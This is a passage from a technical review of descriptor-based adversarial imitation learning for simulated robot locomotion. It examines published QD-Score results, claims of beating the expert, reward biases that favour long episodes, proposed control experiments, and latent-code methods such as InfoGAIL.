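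Under the 2024 formula, right-leg episodes earn 0.5 per step more in bonus than left-leg ones, which is less than the left leg's lead of 0.69, so the learner would still prefer the left leg. The visitation bonus cannot close the gap either, because it differs by at most 0.5 between patterns. With q = 2, right-leg episodes earn more at first. As the learner uses its left leg less, the reward for using it rises, and the two gaits earn the same when the left leg's share falls to about 16 per cent. Real discriminators are far from ideal and PPGA has other ways of reaching new cells, so these figures don't predict coverage, but they suggest that the change from 0.5 to 2 mattered.

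While the right-leg cells are empty, a clean hop and a clumsy one both get 2 from the bonus and 0 from the ideal discriminator, so the reward doesn't favour the clean hop. If the archive ends up with good right-leg gaits, that is mostly because its entry rule compares policies by their true return.

The discriminator's loss is the same as in GAIL and has no term for the bonus or the archive, but the bonus changes the data the discriminator is trained on. In the 2024 version, Wan and colleagues argue that exploration produces more varied state-action pairs and that this, together with descriptor conditioning, reduces the discriminator's overfitting. However, the new pairs all come from the learner, so they are labelled 0. Before the robot starts to hop on its right leg, the discriminator's output for that gait is extrapolated from other data and might be high. Once the robot starts hopping,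 the discriminator is trained on examples of the gait and learns to give them a low output.

Exploration can also make the recorded pairs easier for the discriminator to distinguish from the learner's. As the learner spends less time on the left leg, the discriminator's ideal output for left-leg hops rises, because fewer learner samples resemble the expert's. More varied learner data might discourage a real network from relying on accidental details of the recordings, but the loss does not ensure this. The bonus rewards the policy for leaving the demonstrated gaits but does not limit the discriminator's ability to memorise them.

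## Do descriptor-based methods beat plain adversarial imitation in simulated locomotion?

In the published experiments, a bonus for empty cells usually fills more of the archive than plain GAIL does, as expected. The policies in the filled cells are also better on average, but the best single policy is often worse than plain GAIL's. The evidence comes from one group, in the 2024 and 2025 versions of a paper by Wan and colleagues and a related paper by Yu and colleagues.

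### The shared experiment

All three sets of results use the same experimental design. Wan and colleagues trained policies for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid in Brax, a physics simulator built to run many robots at once. The descriptor is foot contact, and each archive is a 50 by 50 grid.

The expert is PPGA itself, trained on the true reward. The four demonstrations per task, picked from its 500 best policies, vary a good deal in quality:

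| Task | Length in steps | True return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 3,766 to 8,405 | 5,721 |
| Walker2d | 356 to 1,000 | 1,148 to 3,722 | 2,372 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 7,806 to 9,723 | 8,830 |

The Walker2d demonstrations are surprisingly poor. The weakest returned 1,148, while a Walker2d archive trained on the true reward averages 1,891 across all its cells. A policy among the 500 best should normally do better, so this one probably fell early in the episode the researchers happened to record.

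PPGA then runs for 2,000 rounds with each reward model under identical settings, and the published scores are averages over three random seeds. "Plain GAIL" therefore means PPGA using GAIL's reward, and PPGA already uses foot contact to branch into new gaits. The comparison tests the effect of also using the descriptor in the reward, not the difference between an archive and the single policy that GAIL would produce alone.

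The learner gets very little expert data but a great deal of simulated practice. PPGA generates 300 new policies per round and tests each for ten episodes. Over a full run, this comes to 600,000 policies and up to six billion simulated steps, not counting its PPO training.

### The scores

The table gives QD-Scores in millions. The bonus also changed between 2024 and 2025, so comparing the rows for those years does not isolate the effect of conditioning.

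| Reward given to PPGA | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 2.02 | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| GAIL, conditioning and bonus (2024) | 3.24 | 4.12 | 8.47 |
| GAIL, bonus only (2025) | 2.64 | 3.42 | 5.31 |
| VAIL | 4.00 | 2.40 | 5.10 |
| VAIL, conditioning and bonus (2024) | 4.41 | 3.68 | 8.91 |
| DiffAIL | 4.02 | 1.71 | 3.56 |
| DiffAIL, bonus only (2025) | 3.99 | 2.93 | 8.92 |
| mCWAE-WGAIL, conditioning and bonus | 3.80 | 3.07 | 6.40 |
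| True reward (2024) | 6.75 | 3.64 | 5.71 |

Additions to the GAIL, VAIL and DiffAIL rewards raised the score in eleven of the twelve comparisons the table allows. The exception is DiffAIL on HalfCheetah, where the score fell from 4.02 to 3.99, although the abstract of Wan and colleagues' 2025 version reports an improvement in all environments. The abstract gives maximum gains of 185 per cent for GAIL, 42 per cent for VAIL and 150 per cent for DiffAIL. The GAIL and DiffAIL figures come from Humanoid, and the same bonus improved GAIL by only 31 per cent on HalfCheetah and 38 per cent on Walker2d.

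Yu and colleagues compared their complete method, mCWAE-WGAIL with its visitation bonus, mainly with other imitation methods. It scored well above plain GAIL on all three tasks, but on HalfCheetah it scored below plain VAIL and plain DiffAIL, whose reward models get no information about the descriptor.

The choice of reward model can matter more than adding conditioning and the bonus. On HalfCheetah, these additions raised GAIL's score from 2.02 to 3.24, while replacing GAIL with plain VAIL raised it to 4.00. PWIL, an older method, scored 3.75. It has no discriminator and computes a fixed reward in advance from a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations.

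GAIL is a particularly weak baseline on Humanoid. It scores 1.86 million, compared with 5.10 million for VAIL and 4.33 million for GIRIL, which first trains a generative model on the demonstrations and then keeps the reward fixed. The more than fourfold improvement over GAIL is therefore partly due to GAIL's low score. Making the same additions to VAIL improves its Humanoid score by 75 per cent.

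GAIL's poor performance may be partly due to its settings. Wan and colleagues trained the discriminator with a learning rate of 0.0003 on every task. In the large comparison by Orsini and colleagues, the best rate for a discriminator without explicit regularisation was 300 times lower. The two studies trained their discriminators on different schedules, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a lower rate would have been a natural baseline. Without it, we can't tell how much of the Humanoid gain careful tuning of GAIL would have achieved.

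### More cells, better policies, or both?

The figures for the 2024 methods show how much of the gain in QD-Score came from extra cells and how much from better policies. Each entry below gives the result for the plain method first, then for the method with conditioning and bonus.

| | Coverage | Average return | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, HalfCheetah | 68% → 98% | 1,167 → 1,313 | 5,115 → 3,291 |
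| GAIL, Walker2d | 69% → 92% | 1,429 → 1,796 | 4,031 → 5,491 |
| GAIL, Humanoid | 82% → 93% | 924 → 3,618 | 6,278 → 7,228 |
| VAIL, HalfCheetah | 93% → 93% | 1,724 → 1,940 | 5,167 → 5,018 |
| VAIL, Walker2d | 71% → 91% | 1,343 → 1,626 | 3,570 → 4,051 |
| VAIL, Humanoid | 66% → 92% | 3,095 → 3,899 | 7,056 → 6,505 |

GAIL's improvement on HalfCheetah is mostly in coverage. The archive holds 45 per cent more policies, but their average return is only 13 per cent higher. On Humanoid, the improvement is mostly in average return, which almost quadrupled. GAIL already filled 82 per cent of the grid there, so there was little room to add cells.

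The average rose in all six cases, which favours the methods because filling more cells could easily have lowered it. The cells that a search leaves empty tend to be those where competent gaits are hard to find, and filling them with stumbling policies would pull the average down.

A higher average could come from staying upright longer rather than from better locomotion. The true reward also counts stability, so a Humanoid that stays up longer scores more even if it barely moves forward, and the constant in the 2024 bonus encourages staying up. The published scores do not separate distance covered from time spent upright.

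High coverage does not require a bonus or good policies. On HalfCheetah, PWIL filled 99.7 per cent of the grid without a bonus, more than GAIL did with one. On Humanoid, PWIL filled 92 per cent, but the average return was 492 and the best policy in the archive reached only 841.

The best return fell on HalfCheetah for both reward models and on Humanoid for VAIL, and rose in the other three cases. The larger bonus of 2025 made the HalfCheetah result worse, with the return of GAIL's best policy dropping from 5,115 to 2,770. The archive was nearly full, but none of its policies matched the weakest of the four demonstrations, which returned 3,766.

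A likely cause is that the two parts of the reward compete. PPGA has a single search policy, and the rounds it uses to reach empty cells don't improve the fastest gait. Plain GAIL was the better choice on HalfCheetah for a user who needs one good runner. The bonus is worth using if the user needs many different gaits and can accept slower ones.

### The claim of beating the expert

All the papers report better performance than the expert's on Humanoid. Wan and colleagues claim twice the expert's performance in their 2024 abstract and 20 per cent more than the expert's in their 2025 abstract. Yu and colleagues claim 12 per cent more than the expert's.

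"Performance" in these claims means QD-Score. The first claim doesn't match the paper's own results. The GAIL version scores 8.47 million, 48 per cent above the reference of 5.71 million, and the VAIL version scores 8.91 million, 56 per cent above it. Even the paper's highest Humanoid score, 9.28 million for the variant that learned without the expert's actions, is only 63 per cent above the reference.

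The other two percentages agree with the published scores but use different expert scores as the reference. Yu and colleagues' score of 6.40 million is 12 per cent above their reference of 5.71 million. The 2025 version by Wan and colleagues uses a reference of 7.38 ± 2.37 million, and DiffAIL with the bonus scores 8.92 million, which is 21 per cent higher. Yu and colleagues' score would be 13 per cent below that reference.

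The reference is uncertain because it comes from three runs that differed widely. Its range of ± 2.37 million, from 5.01 to 9.75 million, contains every descriptor-based Humanoid score in the table of QD-Scores. A 20 per cent lead over this reference is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

Even if the lead is real, it comes entirely from coverage. The 2024 figures make this easy to check:

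| Humanoid archive (2024) | Cells filled | Average return | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1,249 | 4,570 | 9,691 |
| GAIL, conditioning and bonus | 2,337 | 3,618 | 7,228 |
| VAIL, conditioning and bonus | 2,288 | 3,899 | 6,505 |

If the GAIL version had filled only 1,249 cells at its average of 3,618, its QD-Score would have been 4.5 million, about a fifth below the reference. Its best policy scores 25 per cent below the expert's and also below the weakest Humanoid demonstration, which scored 7,806. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to match the expert's best and average returns with a learned reward and so few demonstrations.

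The Walker2d results support the claim somewhat better. The GAIL version's QD-Score is 4.12 million, above the reference of 3.64 million. Its best policy returned 5,491, nearly as much as the expert's 5,588 and far more than the best demonstration's 3,722. Plain GAIL's best policy also beat every demonstration, with a return of 4,031.

An imitator can outperform its demonstrations in this way partly because they were cut short. The Walker2d demonstrations earned about 3.8 per step on average, so a robot that stayed up for all 1,000 steps at that rate would earn about 3,800. This would account for most of plain GAIL's result but not for 5,491, which also requires a better gait. PPGA's search over hundreds of thousands of candidates probably helped, especially if the archive selected candidates by their true return, as the 2025 version states.

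On HalfCheetah, the best imitation method in the table scored 4.41 million, which is 65 per cent of the 6.75 million that the expert, PPGA with the true reward, achieved.

The comparison with the expert is also uneven, because the imitation methods receive an exploration bonus and the expert does not. In the 2024 runs, the expert, PPGA with the true reward, filled only half of Humanoid's grid, which left many cells for a more exploratory search to fill. In 2025, Wan and colleagues added the same bonus to the true reward, and PPGA then did better still. The earlier lead over the expert therefore reflects how poorly PPGA explores on Humanoid without a bonus, and is no evidence that a reward learned from four episodes is a better guide than the true one.

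### Can the archive cope with hurdles, a weak knee or a slippery floor?

A QD-Score counts every cell equally, including cells with no practical use. To test whether a varied archive is useful in practice, Wan and colleagues changed the conditions after training. They weakened the motor in Humanoid's knee, altered the friction under Walker2d, and placed hurdles in a robot's path. They tested archives trained with GAIL's reward and presented the results as plots, without a table of returns.

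The paper calls this few-shot adaptation, which usually means adjusting to a new situation after a handful of trials, but it involved testing every policy in the archive. Testing a full archive of 2,500 policies on a physical robot would take more than ten hours, even with a single 15-second trial for each, and the robot would fall often. Someone would also have to score each trial, which the simulator did using the true reward.

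Selecting the best policy from an archive favours larger archives, even when their policies are individually no better. Suppose that each policy independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of working with a damaged knee. An archive of 2,056 policies, about the size that plain GAIL produced on Humanoid, then has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one that works, and a full grid has a 71 per cent chance. This advantage is legitimate, since the reason for building an archive is to have spare gaits for emergencies. But it would come from the number of gaits, so a better result after damage would not show that the learned reward had become more accurate.

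The tests would be more informative if they included other archives. An archive trained on the true reward has fewer but better Humanoid policies, and it may well contain a gait that still works with a weak knee. VAIL's plain archive would also be a stronger baseline than GAIL's, whose Humanoid policies were poor on average even before any damage.

### Has anyone else obtained these results?

The papers share several authors, and the 2024 and 2025 versions report the same baseline scores for GAIL, so they aren't independent confirmations. *Generative Quality Diversity Imitation Learning for Robot Skill Acquisition*, a 2025 workshop abstract, repeats the 2024 version's claim of twice the expert's performance on Humanoid in nearly the same words, so it isn't an independent replication either.

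*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) cites the paper by Yu and colleagues, and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) cites both that paper and the 2024 version by Wan and colleagues. These citations don't confirm the reported scores, and no independent rerun of the main experiments seems to have appeared.

Wan and colleagues have published their source code, so the main obstacle to a larger test is computing time. Each run takes about two days, so testing GAIL with and without the bonus on all three tasks, using ten seeds instead of three, would take about 120 days on one graphics processor. A laboratory with a few dozen processors could finish in under a week.

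## Do higher scores show that the reward overfits less?

A higher QD-Score means that an archive holds more policies, better policies or both. The search, the bonus and the archive's entry rule also affect the score, so an increase does not show that the learned reward has become more accurate away from the demonstrations. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues (2025) report how their reward models score expert episodes outside the training set, or how closely the learned reward follows the true return across the archive.

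When Wan and colleagues added their bonus, EBC, to the true reward on Humanoid, coverage rose from about 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent and QD-Score improved significantly. The true reward does not come from demonstrations, so it cannot overfit them. Since EBC can raise scores when there is no overfitting to reduce, a similar rise with GAIL's reward is not evidence that EBC reduced overfitting.

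Policies can also improve without any change in how the discriminator learns. Chirra and colleagues replaced only the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward, and their policies improved.

### Selection by the true return

Wan and colleagues define their problem as having no access to the true reward, yet they admit policies to their archive based on true return, which they call oracle fitness. "Fitness" means return in evolutionary search, and "oracle" means that the value comes from a source the learner would not normally have. They say that Yu and colleagues do the same.

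This selection can improve an archive even if the learned reward is useless. Over a full run, PPGA generates about 600,000 policies for 2,500 cells, or 240 per cell on average. Suppose the true returns of a cell's candidates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 400. The best of 240 candidates then has an expected return of about 2,100. The real effect is probably smaller, because candidates that branch from the same search policy resemble one another.

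Plain GAIL and GAIL with the bonus both benefit from this selection, but perhaps not equally. In the same example, increasing a neglected cell's candidates from 10 to 240 raises its expected best return by about 500, while cutting a crowded cell's candidates from 480 to 240 lowers that cell's by only about 90. A bonus that spreads the search more evenly could therefore improve the average policy without making the learned reward more accurate.

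Wan and colleagues saw significant declines in performance when they used learned rewards to select which policies enter the archive, and they attribute these declines to the changing reward. For example, a mediocre policy might enter early with a learned return of 1,200. By the time a better one arrives, the discriminator may have become stricter, so the better policy gets a return of only 700 and is rejected. PPGA's gradually rising thresholds reduce this problem, but the declines occurred despite them.

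One way to remove the inconsistency would be to save an episode from each archived policy and rescore it with the current discriminator whenever a new policy competes for its cell. For Humanoid, storing one full episode per cell takes about 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and rescoring requires no further simulation. If performance still fell, the likely cause would be a reward that ranks unfamiliar gaits badly, the fault that descriptor methods are supposed to correct. Either this fault or the inconsistent scoring could explain the published declines.

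A user with four recordings and no true reward should not expect to match the published scores, and needs another way to choose among hundreds of thousands of candidates. Distance travelled and time spent upright would be easy to measure in a simulator, but a formula combining them is already a rough reward function, and PPGA could train on it directly. On a physical robot, a person could judge a few dozen gaits by eye, but not 600,000.

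### A bonus for what coverage counts

EBC gives a bonus to episodes that land in empty cells, and coverage counts the filled cells in the same grid, using the same descriptor. Higher coverage therefore shows that the bonus works as an exploration incentive, but gives little evidence about the learned reward. Yu and colleagues' bonus is less directly tied to coverage because it rewards rare foot contacts at single steps, but it also uses the descriptor that defines the grid.

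A fairer measure of variety would be based on a descriptor not used in training. Researchers could take an archive trained on foot contact, sort its policies by torso direction or foot height, and count how many cells of the new grid they fill.

QD-Score has the same problem, because it is the number of filled cells multiplied by their average true return. The average return is less directly connected to the bonus. The table shows how much coverage and average return changed when Wan and colleagues added EBC to each reward model, without conditioning the discriminator on the descriptor.

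| Reward model | HalfCheetah: coverage, average | Walker2d: coverage, average | Humanoid: coverage, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | +45%, −8% | +32%, +5% | +19%, +134% |
| VAIL | +8%, −4% | +28%, +4% | +49%, −4% |
| DiffAIL | 0%, −1% | +70%, +1% | +22%, +105% |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the average return hardly changed, so any gain in QD-Score came almost entirely from filling more cells. Keeping the average steady while filling harder cells is still an achievement. But the average policy improved greatly in only two of the nine comparisons, GAIL and DiffAIL on Humanoid. A more accurate reward could explain those two results, but so could the robots falling less often.

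### Longer episodes as an alternative explanation

Neither paper tests whether the bonus helps by keeping robots upright. That explanation is an inference from the reward formulas, and it builds on a known bias in adversarial imitation. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that a reward that is never negative, such as GAIL's −log(1 − D), favours long episodes however well or badly the discriminator classifies behaviour.

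They illustrate the bias with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner instead moves from state 1 to state 2, goes back, and repeats the first move before it reaches the goal. An ideal discriminator trained on the two gives these outputs:

| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of learner's moves | Ideal output | Reward |
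|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78. On its detour, the learner receives the first reward twice, for a return of about 2.44. The discriminator correctly assigns no reward to the backward move, but the detour still has the higher return because it delays the end of the episode and most moves receive a positive reward.

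The same bias can help when the task is to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues gave an agent on Hopper a fixed, untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every state-action pair. The agent had no demonstrations and earned the same reward at every step, but it reached a true return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning. They conclude that good performance with a strictly positive reward is hard to attribute to what the discriminator has learned.

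The bias does harm on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. A simulated robot arm trained with the usual GAIL reward completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations of such tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by continuing each finished episode in an extra "absorbing" state, marked by an additional input to the discriminator. The discriminator then learns a reward for this state, which would otherwise be zero. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

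The exploration bonuses in the descriptor papers are never negative either. If an episode reaches an empty cell, EBC adds 2 to the reward at every step, so an episode of 200 steps receives a total bonus of 400 and one of 1,000 steps receives 2,000. GAIL's own reward already encourages long episodes, but only weakly when the discriminator is confident. When the discriminator outputs 0.05, GAIL's reward is 0.05 per step, and the bonus is about 40 times as large. PPO rescales rewards in these experiments, so their overall size matters little, but a large bonus makes episode length account for more of the difference between good and bad episodes.

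Much of the improvement on Humanoid, and possibly all of it, could come from the figure staying upright for longer. The standard version of the task gives 5 points for every step on which the figure stays upright. If these experiments used that version, standing for about 185 steps would be enough to match plain GAIL's average return of 924, and standing for about 433 steps would match the average of 2,166 with EBC.

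### Evidence for and against longer survival

The differences between tasks fit this explanation fairly well. A fall ends the episode on Humanoid and Walker2d, but not on HalfCheetah. Wan and colleagues found that EBC had a statistically significant effect on QD-Score in five of six comparisons on Humanoid and Walker2d, and in none of three on HalfCheetah. Yu and colleagues' bonus also helped on Humanoid and Walker2d but hardly on HalfCheetah.

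Results on Hopper, where a fall normally ends the episode, add some support. With foot height as the descriptor, adding EBC to GAIL raised QD-Score by 28 per cent. Both plain GAIL and GAIL with EBC filled every cell, so all of this gain came from better policies.

But HalfCheetah's archive is also easier to fill than Humanoid's. Plain DiffAIL filled 99.7 per cent of the grid, and PPGA with the true reward filled 94.7 per cent, compared with 62 per cent on Humanoid. An exploration bonus can add little when the search already reaches nearly every cell, which explains the results with DiffAIL and probably VAIL. It does not explain the result with GAIL, because plain GAIL filled only 68 per cent of HalfCheetah's grid. EBC raised this to 98 per cent while the average return fell slightly, as one would expect if the bonus improves the average policy only where survival matters. However, plain GAIL's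 runs varied so much that this comparison is weak evidence.

Several results count against survival as the whole explanation. On Walker2d, the average return rose by at most 5 per cent, so the gains there look more like exploration. With VAIL on Humanoid, the average fell. And adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL, did slightly better than plain GAIL on both tasks that end with a fall. AIRL's usual reward is

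r(s, a) = log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)),

which is negative whenever D is below 0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that agents trained on it often end their episodes early to avoid further penalties. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, AIRL's QD-Score on Humanoid was 2.31 million, compared with 1.86 million for GAIL, so a reward that always favours survival was evidently not essential.

Wan and colleagues also varied the demonstrations on Humanoid, and those results are harder to interpret. With EBC, GAIL scored 4.95 million from one demonstration, 5.70 million from four and 5.82 million from ten. Either the reward generalises very well from one episode, or much of the score does not depend on the demonstrations. But when they used the four highest-scoring demonstrations instead of four varied ones, the score fell to 4.07 million. A reward for only survival and novelty would not depend on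 which gaits the expert showed, so the learned reward must contribute something, and a run without demonstrations would show how much.

### Controls for episode length

The check that takes the least compute is to rerun the policies in existing archives, which requires no new training. Researchers could record how long each episode lasts and split the true return into its terms for forward progress, staying upright and saving energy. If GAIL with EBC produces Humanoids that stand for longer but travel no further, the reward has not improved their walking.

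The run without demonstrations could fix the discriminator's output at 0.5, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, and keep PPGA, the bonus and the archive's entry rule. The resulting QD-Score would be the baseline that any learned reward has to beat.

A control run whose bonus doesn't depend on reaching a new cell would separate the effect of rewarding survival from that of rewarding novelty. EBC's average bonus starts near 2 per step, when every cell is empty, and falls as the archive fills. The control run would give every step of every episode the average bonus that EBC gave at the same stage of training, so the incentive to stay upright would be about as strong on average. If the Humanoid gain remained, exploration would be an unlikely cause.

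Researchers could also centre the bonus on zero. If episodes that reach empty cells supply 30 per cent of the steps in a batch, EBC's bonus averages 0.6 per step. Subtracting that average leaves +1.4 for steps in those episodes and −0.6 for steps in familiar ones. The bonus then no longer encourages staying upright in general, but it creates an incentive to end familiar episodes early. A zero-mean bonus would therefore be hard to interpret without the constant one.

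Fixed-length episodes avoid that difficulty. On Humanoid and Walker2d, the simulator would continue to 1,000 steps even after a fall, as it does on HalfCheetah, so no policy could earn a larger bonus by lasting longer. The true reward should give no points for lying on the ground. Continuing after a fall would change the task, because a fallen robot could fill cells by waving its feet, so both plain GAIL and GAIL with the bonus would have to run with fixed-length episodes. If the gain from the bonus disappeared, that would suggest it came from longer survival. If it remained, it would have to come from better exploration or a better reward.

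### A direct test of the reward

Even these controls would test the reward only through the policies it produces. Researchers can also test the reward model itself. Wang and colleagues did this for DiffAIL, measuring both recognition of new expert episodes and correlation with the true return. *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method's reward models align more closely with the true reward and lead to better policies.

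For the descriptor methods, the expert's own archive could supply the test episodes. On Humanoid it fills about 1,550 cells, so it contains many gaits that the four demonstrations do not show. The discriminator would score four groups of episodes:

| Group | Comparison to make |
|---|---|
| A. The four demonstrations used in training | Reference |
| B. New episodes by the same four policies | Much lower than A suggests memorisation |
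| C. Good gaits from other cells | Much lower than B suggests a localised reward |
| D. Poor gaits from the same cells as C | Should be lower than C |

Group D is necessary because a reward model that gives every episode the same score would pass the first two comparisons. The comparisons should use the average reward per step. With total reward, even a constant reward per step would give long episodes higher scores, and long episodes tend to have high true returns on Humanoid and Walker2d.

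Raw scores from two training runs are not directly comparable, because a discriminator's ideal output depends on the learner it trained against. A more robust measure is how often the discriminator gives a good gait from group C a higher reward than a poor one from the same cell, which guessing would achieve 50 per cent of the time. The discriminator keeps changing during training, so researchers should repeat the test at several points.

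With more than two policies per cell, they could calculate a rank correlation between learned reward and true return. Spearman's version is

1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Suppose the true return ranks five policies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the learned reward ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 0.8. PPGA generates enough candidates to do this in many cells, provided that researchers also save some of those the archive rejects.

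Plotting these correlations against each cell's distance from the nearest demonstration would show where the reward is useful. A localised reward would rank policies well near the demonstrations and no better than chance far from them. If conditioning or the bonus reduces this kind of overfitting, the correlations in distant cells should rise. If QD-Score rises but those correlations do not, the gain must have another cause.

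The last test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it from random weights, with no exploration bonus and no selection by true return. PPGA's foot-contact terms could steer the policy towards a chosen cell, so that the test includes gaits the expert never showed. Success would be strong evidence that the reward can guide learning by itself. Failure would be ambiguous for GAIL. Once learner and expert match, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so its frozen reward is constant even though training has succeeded. To avoid this, researchers could train a final discriminator against learner episodes from all stages of training and freeze that one. They should also train a policy on a constant reward for comparison, since on Hopper such a policy reached a third of the expert's return.

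## What can be done when no suitable descriptor is known in advance?

Descriptor conditioning, the exploration bonus and the archive all rely on a descriptor that somebody chose before training. Foot contact suits walking because gaits visibly differ in how they use the feet, and because a program can compute contact for both the expert and the learner. On other tasks, either condition can fail.

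When a two-legged robot stands at a table and picks up a mug, its foot-contact descriptor is m = (1, 1) whether it takes the mug by the handle or the rim, so every policy lands in the same archive cell. A useful descriptor might record which part of the mug the fingers touch, but someone has to think of that first. The descriptor must also be computable from the demonstrations. If these are camera images, a program has to estimate finger contact from them, and if its errors differ between the expert's images and the learner's, the discriminator can use those errors to distinguish expert from learner.

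Even for walking, the right descriptor depends on what the archive is for. Wan and colleagues used policies sorted by foot height for the hurdle tests, and policies sorted by foot contact for the weak knee and the slippery floor. They could match the descriptor to each problem because they knew the problems in advance. The choice of descriptor also affects how varied an archive looks. With plain GAIL on Humanoid, PPGA filled 82 per cent of the grid for foot contact, 53 per cent for torso direction and 41 per cent for foot height, though the last figure varied widely between runs.

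The alternative is to learn a code that describes behaviour. Researchers have tried this since at least 2017, and their methods differ mainly in which network receives the code.

### Giving the code to the policy

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, wanted to separate different styles in a mixed set of demonstrations that nobody had labelled. Their policy π(a|s, c) receives a code c, which the algorithm draws at random for each episode and keeps until the episode ends. The discriminator still receives only the state and the action. With outputs near 1 for the expert, the objective is

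min over π, Q and max over D of E_E[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁ · L_I − λ₂ · H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The new term is

L_I = E[log Q(c | s, a)] + H(c).

Q is a third network that predicts the code from the learner's behaviour, and H(c) is the entropy of the codes. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is 0.69. L_I is then 0.59 if Q always gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, and 0 if Q always gives both codes a probability of 0.5. Training therefore rewards the policy for behaving differently under different codes. Without this term, the policy could ignore c.

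In one experiment, a person made 80 recordings, each 100 frames long, of a simulated car passing another vehicle, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. After training, Q assigned 81.9 per cent of the expert's state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4 per cent for K-means, a standard clustering method. Plain GAIL mixed the two manoeuvres, and its car passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator scoring each state-action pair separately, which lets a policy match most of the pairs without matching any whole recording. They also gave the policy a constant reward for every step without a crash, so its driving was not due to the learned reward alone.

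InfoGAIL's discriminator has the same inputs and loss as GAIL's, so it can memorise the recordings just as easily. The latent code only determines which of the demonstrated behaviours the policy imitates. If the expert hops only on its left leg, the discriminator is still not trained to reward hopping on the right.

The information term also rewards any difference that Q can detect, however trivial. Two codes could stand for two gaits, or for the same gait with and without a slight wobble. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing latent-variable methods did not properly imitate individual behaviours in its experiments.

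*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a few labels. It splits the code into a category c, such as running forwards or balancing, and a continuous part ε for variations within a category. It adds two terms to InfoGAIL's objective. The first trains Q to predict the labels on a small labelled subset. The second trains Q to sort the unlabelled recordings into clear categories, in proportions that the algorithm learns because some behaviours may be much rarer than others. The discriminator again does not receive the code.

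Between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the demonstrations had labels, but the full data sets were large. On a reaching task with a robot arm, 0.1 per cent of the data was two episodes per behaviour, which implies at least about 2,000 episodes in total. On Humanoid, with 2 per cent labelled, the match between codes and true behaviours scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for InfoGAIL. The user still has to know how many categories there are and find examples of each.

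### Giving the code to the discriminator

The simplest code to give a discriminator is a label. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017), the discriminator receives a label for the current behaviour, so that one policy can learn several behaviours at once. This requires a label for every recording.

*Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) replaces the label with a learned embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises a whole demonstration. An encoder takes the demonstration's states and outputs a Gaussian distribution over embeddings z. Two further networks each receive a sample of z and the current state. One is trained to reproduce the expert's action and the other to predict the next state, so z must carry information about how the expert moves. A penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a simple default.

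Adversarial training comes second. The algorithm picks a demonstration, computes its z, and runs the policy with that z. The discriminator then maximises

E_z{E_E[log D(s, a | z)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a | z))]},

where the expert's pairs come from the demonstration behind z and the learner's pairs from the episode run with the same z. The reward is −log(1 − D(s, a | z)), with an upper limit.

Every z is equally common in the demonstrations and in the policy's data, so the two are matched when compared, which the foot-contact methods do not achieve. A policy running with the code for a slow walk no longer loses reward for being slower than most of the demonstrations.

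For a two-legged walker, the researchers recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 400 steps, 20 from each of 60 policies that differed in speed and style. GAIL without the code blended the behaviours and produced far less variety. Adversarial training with the code matched the demonstrated speeds more closely than the supervised policy it built on. For a humanoid with 56 driven joint angles, they used 250 demonstrations from six controllers, and adversarial training made falls much rarer. The humanoid's discriminator received only part of the state, mostly the positions of the hands, feet and other end points. A person chose those features, so this part of the method still depended on design.

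Wang, Merel and colleagues describe the result as an unlimited supply of reward functions, each tailored to a different trajectory. These rewards are deliberately localised, which helps the policy keep every demonstrated gait, but the reward for a left-leg hop's code still favours a left-leg hop. Changing z might produce a gait between two demonstrated ones. In a reaching task with a robot arm, blending the embeddings of two demonstrations produced movements that ended between the two targets. But that test used the supervised policy, so it does not show that the discriminator gives useful rewards for blended codes.

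Matching also leaves less data for each comparison. If every demonstration has its own z, the discriminator has only one recording for each code. A network can learn what similar codes have in common from 1,200 recordings, but it has little to generalise from when there are only four.

### Inferring the reward from one demonstration

Two methods from 2019 use earlier tasks to make up for a shortage of demonstrations on a new one. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) proposes a method called PEMIRL, which trains on demonstrations of many related tasks without labels for which task each one shows. A network q(m|τ) infers a context m from a demonstration τ. Here m is a learned code for the task, not a foot-contact average. The reward f(s, a, m) depends on this context.

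The discriminator has a special form,

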